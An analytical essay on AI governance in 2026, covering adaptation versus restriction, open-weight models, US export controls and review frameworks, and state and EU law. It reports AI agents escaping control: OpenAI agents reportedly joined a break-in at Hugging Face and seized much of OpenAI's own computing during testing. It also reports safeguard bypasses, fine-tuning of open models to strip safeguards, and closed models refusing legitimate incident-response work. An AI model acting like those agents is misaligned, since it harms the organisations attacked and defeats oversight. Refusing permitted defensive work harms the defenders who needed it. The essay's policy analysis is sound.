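The adaptations discussed so far are meant to keep institutions doing what they did before. In *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024) consider this aim too modest. They criticise AI governance that is merely "reactive, punitive, status-quo-defending" and want governments to use the arrival of AI to spread power and prosperity more widely. Danielle Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard, calls the underlying theory power-sharing liberalism. According to this theory, a just society needs political equality, institutions open to everyone, and the material conditions for people to flourish.

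They distinguish capability risk from interaction risk, using the example of software that helps judges decide on bail. If developers train it on racially biased records, it will recommend biased decisions, which is a capability risk that testing the software can reveal. If judges rely on it for more and more of their decisions, the public may stop regarding the court as legitimate, even if the software is accurate. Licensing the model would not prevent this interaction risk, because the cause lies in how the court works.

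By this standard, the Freelancer employers adapted badly. They recovered some of the lost information but gave established workers an advantage. A short paid trial might reveal ability just as well and give newcomers a chance.

The roadmap sets six tasks for governments: reduce harm from making and using the technology, block bad actors, keep human mastery over emerging capabilities, steer development towards public goods, train people, and strengthen democracy's ability to direct technology. Blocking bad actors and keeping human mastery may well require limits on models, so Allen and colleagues do not oppose restriction. Their list is so broad that it does little to help a government with a fixed budget decide what to do first.

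### Who would do the work

Adaptation needs many more people to act than restriction does. A president can order a few companies to withhold a model. Protecting hospitals, power grids and schools requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of organisations to change how they work. In their May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government is bad at this. They blame decades of accumulated veto points and procedure, and call the government's record on resilience "underwhelming". They think this weakness helps explain why restriction looks attractive.

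Others agree that the work of adapting institutions is behind. RAND (2026), a policy research organisation, wants resilience to be the central goal of AI policy and concludes that the current wait-and-see approach has failed to strengthen institutions. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. This weakens the hope that slow adoption will leave time to prepare.

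Weak government is a problem for restriction too. An agency that can't help hospitals repair their software may not be able to judge a frontier model or trace smuggled chips. But a weak licensing office has only a few companies to watch, whereas poor adaptation leaves gaps in thousands of places, any of which an attacker could exploit.

Narayanan and Kapoor count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but the costs then fall on schools, courts and hospitals, which did not create the problem. In their 2025 essay, they suggest taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts, and a government could fund other kinds of adaptation in the same way. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that this spending is also in countries' own interest, because those that cope well with repeated AI accidents could gain more in the long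 run than those that build the best models first. He supports this with scenarios, since the competition is too recent to have produced evidence.

### Dangers that nobody predicted

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts much of the case for treating AI as normal. He calls the original essay one of the best and wisest pieces of writing about AI, and notes that American growth was average and unemployment still below 5%. His objection concerns danger. AI models develop abilities that even their developers did not expect, which he thinks sets AI apart from earlier technologies and may justify stopping companies from selling some products. He also takes seriously the possibility that AI, unlike world-changing technologies such as cars, will begin to improve itself. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave this a 60% chance of happening by 2028.

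Narayanan and Kapoor had already partly replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They argue that powerful technologies have always had unforeseen effects because the effects depend on how people use them. Most observers were surprised by chatbots that flatter users and seem to worsen their delusions, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened by then. A writer sympathetic to their view still objects to the word "normal" in a Prospect essay, because AI systems, unlike earlier machines, do not behave in understandable ways.

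Unpredictability makes both policies harder. A regulator can't test for an ability that nobody has thought of, and an institution can't prepare a specific defence against it. General precautions such as backup power and spare hospital beds don't require a forecast, but they take time to build. Thompson's objection is strong here because slow adoption delays the benefits of AI more than it delays attacks. Criminals can use a new model without the reorganisation that a factory needs. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this point about attackers in their reply to Thompson. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique posted on an online forum, adds that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and isn't evidence of how powerful the technology is.

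### Loss of control

Adapting institutions is a plausible way to address gradual dependence on AI. Bernardi and colleagues suggest limiting automation in high-stakes work until the systems have proved trustworthy, and requiring human approval and audits for important decisions. They also suggest an agency that could remove harmful AI decision-makers, much as competition authorities break up monopolies.

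Adapting to a system that deliberately evades its operators is much harder. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment, where an AI acts against its developers' intentions on a disastrous scale, a speculative risk. They meant that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the question, as further measurements settled whether an asteroid would hit the Earth. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the uncertainty is more like that about nuclear war, which observation can't remove in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected organisations to give AI important work only after it had done less important work reliably, and they relied on the same defences that are used against human attackers. They acknowledged that encouraging open models, which they favoured, could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

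In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said they had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. They did this during testing, before any organisation had decided to trust them with important work, so gradual adoption offered no protection.

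In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI would improve at cyberattacks. But they maintain that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they call for more research on control, practical tools based on that research, and standards for how AI companies run themselves.

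These proposals would not necessarily limit which models a company may build, but most of them apply to work inside the laboratory rather than to outside institutions. Kapoor and Narayanan even describe the standards as a key way to pace the frontier, the same phrase that Amodei and the laboratory employees use. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with capabilities if companies and governments invest enough. Russell asks how people could keep power "forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves", a problem that stronger hospitals and courts would not solve.

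## The case for keeping model weights open

Supporters of open weights worry more about the power AI systems give their owners than about how people can keep power over the systems, which is Russell's concern. If anyone can download a capable model, no single company or government can decide who may use AI. The hospitals, universities and security teams that have to adapt can also build defences without a developer's permission.

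Much of the technology industry made the case for open weights to the US government on 24 July 2026, in the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and Microsoft led the effort, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026). Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 a week earlier, and officials in Washington had begun to talk of cracking down on Chinese AI.

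### What the companies want to protect

The companies compare AI today with software in the 1980s. Programmers who shared their code challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of it, and open-source software now supports most of the internet.

The most obvious benefit of open weights is that a start-up or university can build on an advanced model without training one, and can save the most expensive models for the few jobs that need them. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that open weights suit machines that can't wait for a distant data centre, such as a search-and-rescue drone that must keep flying when its connection fails. Researchers also depend on open weights, which featured in 44% of this year's research papers that used a single family of models, according to a count cited in NDTV's *The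 Great AI Rift*.

Open weights also increase competition, because many firms can host the same model and must compete on price. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that open models limit what closed developers can charge even if few customers switch. This matters because large companies' use of open models has fallen, according to NDTV, while they pay extra for managed services and the best performance.

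Open weights also give customers control. A business that builds on a closed service depends on that developer's prices and rules. If it runs an open-weight model itself, it can keep its data in-house, retrain the model for its own work and move to another supplier of computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* confirms the benefits for access and privacy, but its judgement that they may outweigh the added risk applies only to models not capable enough to be dangerous.

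The companies' remaining arguments, which are about safety, are much more disputed. They say that many independent teams can examine an open model and find its weaknesses, while a closed model can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They add that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength to detect and simulate attacks. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they also worry about many products depending on the same few models.

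The letter's signatories also admit that a developer loses control of weights on release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people download gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, more than 3 million times a month. Users have also retrained thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

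The companies conclude that governments should manage this risk without banning open weights. They ask governments to provide computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest in public datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also defend distillation as an ordinary way to improve a model, and want narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying from closed models.

The companies' argument about defence has a gap, because a closed model could also help defenders if its developer let enough of them use it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, urged Anthropic to do this with Claude Mythos by offering it to everyone as a service (Axios, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, 2026). To show that defenders need the weights themselves, the companies need to give a case where access through a service was not enough.

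### Who signed, and what they sell

Twenty-five companies signed at first, according to Lichtenberg (2026). Willison counted 235 by 2 August, and the list later grew to about 270. It includes chip makers, cloud providers, investors and hundreds of businesses that build products on other companies' models.

Most of them would profit from the policy they recommend. Every downloaded model needs chips to run, and Huang told Axios that "free AI should be great for chips". Cloud providers can rent out computers to run the models, and software firms can build their products on cheaper AI. Meta earns its money from advertising, so giving a model away costs it little and hurts rivals who charge for theirs.

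Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, signed the letter over the following weekend. Days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Signing required little of OpenAI, since the letter calls for restraint by governments, not for companies to release models. Meta, another supporter, releases both closed and open models. In October it launched Muse Wonder, a closed frontier model, and three days later published the weights of a different model, Muse Spark Open, as Patience reports.

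Anthropic, the one leading American laboratory that did not sign, has a commercial interest on the other side of the debate. If open models win, AI becomes more like a commodity, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that this could reduce Anthropic's and OpenAI's profits just as both prepare to go public. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in November of exaggerating the dangers to stay in control. But Amodei was already raising concerns in July 2023, when he told a Senate hearing that an uncontrolled release is "entirely out of your hands", while describing the risks from the open models of that time as relatively limited, according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*.

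Commercial interest therefore predicts fairly well who supports open weights, but it can't tell a government whether they are right.

### The argument from concentrated power

Some people defend open weights because they fear that, without them, only a few companies and government agencies will have capable models, and nobody outside those organizations will be able to stop them from misusing that power.

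Howard (2023) developed this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* as a reply to *Frontier AI Regulation*, the licensing proposal by Anderljung and colleagues. He writes that a general-purpose model resembles a computer or a pen because no developer can guarantee that it will never do harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore deny the public direct access to the model and allow only a filtered service.

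The company's own staff would still have the full model. They could retrain it, study its inner workings and use it to build the next one faster, so their lead would grow. The company could shape what people read and believe, and it would know more than even the government supervising it. The licensing board would also be powerful, since it would decide who may build the technology.

Howard also expects restriction to fail against the people it is meant to stop. Criminals can get the weights through bribery, blackmail or theft. A large company or a state could train its own model for about $100 million, which is his estimate of the cost of training GPT-4. Restriction would therefore leave the full technology to those with money or few scruples and limit everyone else to the filtered version.

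He would regulate how people use models. Anyone who does harm with a model would be liable, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it and sometimes pass an audit. Laboratories with machines that print DNA would need better security. These measures are a form of adaptation. He admits that open source is no "silver bullet".

Howard argues that licensing is unnecessary if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, and that it hands power to a few if AI becomes extraordinarily powerful. But an extraordinarily powerful model would also be dangerous in the hands of everyone. Howard answers that most people are not malicious and would use AI to protect one another, which works only where many defenders can stop a few attackers. He also thought society had plenty of time, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1%. But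 employees of the leading laboratories now warn that their companies may be close to automating AI research.

In 2023, more than 1,800 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, including LeCun, Narayanan and the Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa. The signatories acknowledged that malicious people can abuse open models, but warned that hastily adopting the wrong regulation could concentrate power. Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, predicted in a statement to the US Senate that year that restrictive licensing would make a few dominant companies "AI's gatekeepers".

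Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, revived the argument in August 2026 in a 6,500-word essay published alongside a small open-weight model. He wrote that it seems "inherently problematic" to think safety requires an extreme concentration of power, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI*. He also wants people to have private AI agents whose data even Meta can't see, though Meta may currently use nearly every conversation with its assistant for training, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

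Open weights are a good check on the control that companies and governments have over access to AI models. Customers can leave a company that raises its prices or changes what its model will discuss. A government can order a closed service offline, as the United States did with two Anthropic models in 2026, but it can't switch off copies on thousands of private machines.

Open models are a weaker check on an organisation that secretly uses something better. A company that publishes last year's model and keeps this year's for itself still has its advantage. A published model is also available to the governments that supporters of open release fear. The largest models need data-centre hardware, so those who already own many chips can do the most with them. The argument therefore supports having some strong open models more than it supports publishing any particular one. *Frontier Open-Weight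 AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) takes a similar position, counting the spread of power and access for poorer regions among the benefits of open release but leaving the decision on each frontier model to an assessment of its risks.

### When a closed model refused to help

The companies' best example of a defender who needed the weights is Hugging Face, which was broken into in July 2026. The attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on one of Hugging Face's machines, then stole passwords and other credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's monitoring system, which uses language models, detected the intrusion. The security team then had to work out what the attacker had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

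Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company first sent the log to leading commercial models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Brookings quotes a later account in which Hugging Face named Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable as the models that refused much of the work.

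The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers. It helped them reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. The credentials in the log also never left their network. The team used a version that Nvidia had compressed to run faster, which was possible only because Z.ai had published the weights.

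According to The Indian Express, several security researchers had already complained that the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models stopped legitimate defensive work.

The case is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model they can run themselves, but weaker evidence about whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the intruders were its own closed models, so open weights did not help this attack, but another attacker could use GLM-5.2 as freely as the defenders did.

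Closed developers could also fix part of the problem by verifying security teams in advance and lifting the refusals for them. That would not help a victim unwilling to send stolen passwords to another company during an attack. Hugging Face concluded that defenders should choose and test a capable model before an incident and have it ready on their own machines. It added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

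### Amodei's reply

Three days after the letter, Anthropic published Amodei's response. He wrote that the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also opposed barring American businesses from using Chinese models, because legitimate American businesses are not the likely attackers.

He accepted most of the economic case, agreeing that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He rejected the claims that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely and, like Hendrycks and colleagues, used biology as his example. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily bought materials, while developing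 a defense would take years.

The Hugging Face case does not settle this question, because people defending computer systems can fix a vulnerability within hours of finding it. The two sides could each be right about a different capability.

Amodei shares the fear of concentrated power, but he worries most about an authoritarian government building the strongest models and using them for war and repression. Such a government could train a model in secret and give it only to its army, so it would make little difference whether other companies publish weights. He therefore wants tighter controls on chips and action against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.

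To prevent misuse, he returns to his June proposal for mandatory tests of sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. He says the tests should determine whether openness adds danger, and that they would have to be global and include China.

Mike Masnick replied on the technology site Techdirt (2026) that Amodei opposes a ban on open models while asking the government to remove the conditions that make good ones possible. He argues that if a test can find dangerous capabilities regardless of how a model acquired them, a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. He also warns that compulsory testing can become expensive paperwork that only the largest companies can afford.

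Masnick is right about distillation as far as misuse is concerned, but Amodei mainly wants a crackdown on it to slow rival states. A crackdown would still have the effect Masnick fears, since some of the companies Amodei accuses also release the strongest open models. Masnick's warning about cost is the familiar regulatory capture objection, which Amodei's threshold partly answers.

Safety testing is a harder problem for open developers than cost. A company whose closed model fails a test can add filters and monitor its customers. A company that wants to publish weights can't rely on these measures, so it has to make the model itself safe or keep it private. The same rule could therefore approve a closed model and block an open one with identical abilities. That is fair if releasing the weights makes the model more dangerous, but otherwise it gives closed developers an unfair advantage.

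### Weights without the data

Masnick also relies on the history of open-source software, where public code has often led to faster repairs. The comparison is weaker for models because a programmer can find a faulty line by reading source code, but nobody can find a fault in a model by reading its billions of weights.

Landay agrees with the companies that closed models concentrate power, but thinks their letter doesn't go far enough. If "open" means only that people can download a model, he says, the result is the "same concentration of power, different flag". People who have only the weights can't trace how the training data gave a model its cultural assumptions, he told Stanford HAI, or properly check how fairly it represents different groups. He wants developers to release the code, the tools and either the training data or a thorough account of it that others can audit.

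This seriously weakens the companies' claim about outside scrutiny, but not their claims about price, privacy or emergency defence, for which the weights are enough. Companies also have reason to keep their training data secret, because publishing all of it would make copyright lawsuits easier to bring. Anthropic settled one over pirated books for $1.5 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

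Landay therefore wants universities to build leading models themselves, because they can plan beyond the next product and publish work for others to check. They would need far more computing power than they have, so the public support that the companies request would have to be generous.

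## What happened when governments restricted models

In June 2026 a US government order took two leading closed models offline. Until then Washington had relied on voluntary testing. By May, Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, but it had no permanent basis in law and couldn't stop a release.

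### A voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Much of it adapts institutions to AI by directing agencies to strengthen federal computer systems, set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and distributes repairs, and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools.

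Under Section 3, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order sets no limit on the time between that release and the later public release.

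The same section states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several gaps in a voluntary review: a major developer may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or 30 days may be too short to find the danger. A federal store of sensitive details about models would also attract attackers.

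The disclaimer covers only Section 3, so the government could still use powers it had under other laws. It did so ten days later.

### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling cyberattacks. It released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations for defensive work.

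On 12 June, a Commerce Department letter barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model without a licence, even inside the United States. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone.

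The Commerce Department often sends private letters telling a company that it needs an export licence, for example to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation meant to keep goods from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never treated a model as a controlled item, or remote use of a model as an export. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had concluded that remote use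 of cloud software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill that would give Commerce power over remote access. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, which made an early ruling on these questions less likely.

The case for restricting Fable 5 looks weak, although most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in that conclusion. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one instance it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including a much weaker Claude model and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from Moonshot. If those tests are right,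 the order took away a capability from Anthropic's customers that attackers could still get by downloading Kimi K2.7.

The order was also poorly matched to the danger. The bypass concerned Fable 5, but the order also cut off vetted defenders from Mythos 5. It treated users differently by nationality, although an American criminal could have used the same bypass. Export law may explain the mismatch, since it controls what foreigners receive and has little to do with domestic crime.

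On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners using Mythos 5 from the controls. It lifted the remaining controls on both models four days later, and Fable 5 was back on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flags harmless programming requests more often. The government still hadn't published its evidence.

Anthropic wants any government power to block releases to follow a transparent process set out in statute. It warned that if a narrow bypass of a model's safeguards were enough to recall it, nearly all releases by frontier developers would stop, because no model fully resists bypasses. A regulator would therefore need a scale for rating how severe a bypass is. Anthropic and several partners have proposed one that considers how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps,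 how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find it.

### Approval for OpenAI's customers

Some people suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic, because the Pentagon had already designated the company a supply-chain risk. But two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, which suggests a wider policy.

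Dawn reported that OpenAI had agreed to let the government approve every customer, and that the two episodes were increasing users' interest in open-weight models. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* describes the arrangement more mildly, as a preview for partners whose participation the company had "shared with the government". OpenAI said this process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company accepted the arrangement as a short-term step while the government worked out a repeatable process.

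The general release followed on 9 July, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). The 13-day delay was not much shorter than Anthropic's shutdown, but it did less damage because OpenAI's customers were waiting for a new product, while Anthropic's lost one they had already built into their work.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its framework for reviewing models on 1 August and decided to keep it private. The threshold for which models it covers is classified, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials share that threshold with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The framework as a whole isn't classified, but a White House official said that didn't mean the government had to broadcast it.

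Some of the contents of Trump's AI framework leaked after officials previewed it to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Open models fall outside it, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that nothing in the text should be read as restricting them "once they've been released". That wording is less clear about open-weight models that haven't been released yet. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies they might extend the framework to these models.

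Some developers of open models did not welcome the exemption because they feared that customers would prefer closed models that could advertise government approval, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Open-model developers were also generally absent from the preview. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the largest laboratories, as Stan reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). This is an unusual form of regulatory capture because the rules burden the big companies, but only those companies know what the rules are.

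The nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued a week earlier to obtain the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Joe Allen (2026) writes for the group that the executive branch is now choosing which companies may release products and which customers get them. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) described it in *The Many Open Questions* as a "de facto" licensing system, a phrase others had used in June. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) objected that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

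The law lets a company release a model without submitting it, so "licensing" is too strong a term. In practice, though, developers of closed models have good reason to cooperate after seeing what Commerce did to Anthropic. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) thinks laboratories have probably concluded that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

De Mooy accepts review before release in principle and asks for rules that outsiders can check. Under De Mooy's proposal, a developer would be able to predict before training ends whether the review will cover its model. The review would have a maximum length, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. The government would publish how it chooses trusted partners, of which there were roughly 100 by August, and developers would get written reasons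 and a right of appeal. Congress and the public would get regular figures on reviews and their results.

None of this requires publishing the tests themselves, which could help a developer train a model to pass them. Export rules have long combined secret assessments with public thresholds, such as encryption key length. But in June the government reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

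In late September, Trump and technology executives signed a more open arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team and an outside auditor check the controls, and put an independent board committee in charge of fixing faults. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is voluntary and specifies neither a common auditor nor a single testing method.

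### State laws and bills in Congress

California and New York require AI developers to disclose information about their largest models, but not to get approval before releasing them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. Before or when they deploy a new model of that size, they must publish a report on its abilities and intended uses. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, but it can't stop a release.

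New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law creates an office of AI transparency within the state's financial regulator, according to Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026). The final version largely follows SB 53 and uses the same thresholds for the largest developers, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The legislature's original bill would have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this rule.

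Computing power is a convenient threshold because developers know how much they will use before training begins. De Mooy warns that it is a poor measure of danger, because better methods produce equally capable models with less of it, and later fine-tuning can change what a model does without crossing the threshold. The fine-tuning problem is particularly relevant to open-weight models.

Congress may override the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would make the same duties federal law and permanently ban state rules. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi was reluctant to accept that ban. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since been rewriting the bill to displace only weaker state laws.

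The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would go much further. Commerce would write regulations for "covered foundation models", and before releasing one, a developer would have to give the NSA access to the model, its safety tests and information about its training. The NSA would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but MeriTalk reports that it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

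That deadline improves on the June order, which does not provide for what happens when the 30 days run out. The bill is still in committee and will lapse when the new Congress meets in January unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will then control both the House and the Senate, so its sponsors may find more support if they reintroduce it.

### The European Union's rules

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. They must also give technical documentation to companies that build on their models, and to regulators on request.

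Under the Act, a model carries "systemic risk" if its capabilities could cause serious harm across the Union. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer doesn't need the European Commission's permission to release such a model, but must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the market.

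The open-source exemption frees developers from supplying technical documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data, which give researchers a little of the information Landay wants. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. The Commission's guidelines exclude models whose licences require some commercial users to make a separate agreement, so Kimi K3 would probably not qualify.

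The exemption ends once a model has systemic risk. An open-weight developer then has the same duties as the developer of a closed model, although some make less sense for open weights. For example, protecting the weights from theft is useful only until the developer publishes them.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, left these duties in place and banned apps that make fake nude images of people. It postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that mark exams, choose job applicants or assist judges, to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU has therefore kept its rules on models but delayed many of its rules on how institutions use them. Once they take effect, the delayed rules would also apply to a downloaded model run in a school or court.

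European legislation has been slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without rules for general-purpose models, and it could not fine developers for breaking such rules until more than five years later. The US Commerce Department acted by letter three days after Anthropic's release. But European developers could read and dispute their duties before those duties applied, while Anthropic learned of its duties on a Friday evening. A well-designed emergency power could be nearly as fast as the Commerce letter if the law set the standard of evidence in advance.

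### What governments can ask of an open-weight developer

These regimes differ most in what they demand before a developer publishes weights.

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Before an open-weight release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Withdrawn for Anthropic's models; courts have yet to test the power | Possibly a licence, if Commerce treats publication as an export | Very little, since export rules generally exclude published information |
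| Federal review framework | Voluntary and unpublished | Nothing, since it covers closed models | Nothing |
| California's SB 53 | In force | A public report; a risk plan from large developers | Incident reports from the developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| American AI Security Act | Bill in committee | NSA review and changes, if the regulations cover the model | New review of a substantially modified version |
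| EU AI Act, ordinary model | In force | Copyright policy and summary of training data | Updates from the developer |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | In force | Notification, testing and risk reduction | Incident reports; withdrawal from sale, but not from private computers |

Almost everything in the last column is the original developer's responsibility. Someone who downloads a model and trains it to stop refusing requests usually has no duties under these laws. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model becomes its new provider only if the change uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original, and removing safeguards takes far less. Open-weight developers also have a harder time writing incident reports, because they can't see what people do with the downloaded copies.

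After a model is released, governments can regulate the businesses around it more easily than the model itself. The CHINA FIREWALL Act, a bill introduced in October, would keep Chinese open-weight models off American government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large providers to be able to shut down a model they run for customers. It exempts downloaded weights because, as thezvi points out, nobody can build such a switch for them. He supports the bill and argues that a law can't both let everyone publish any open model they like and control catastrophic risks. The state disclosure laws avoid this conflict only because they don't forbid any releases.

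### Whether weights are protected speech

An American law that required permission before publishing model weights could be challenged under the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which make people get permission before they speak, but it remains unclear whether weights are speech.

The closest precedents are the restrictions on encryption software that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued because he needed an export licence to post such software online. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that his source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. Another appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. But in 2001 a third upheld an order against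 publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the code did rather than what it expressed.

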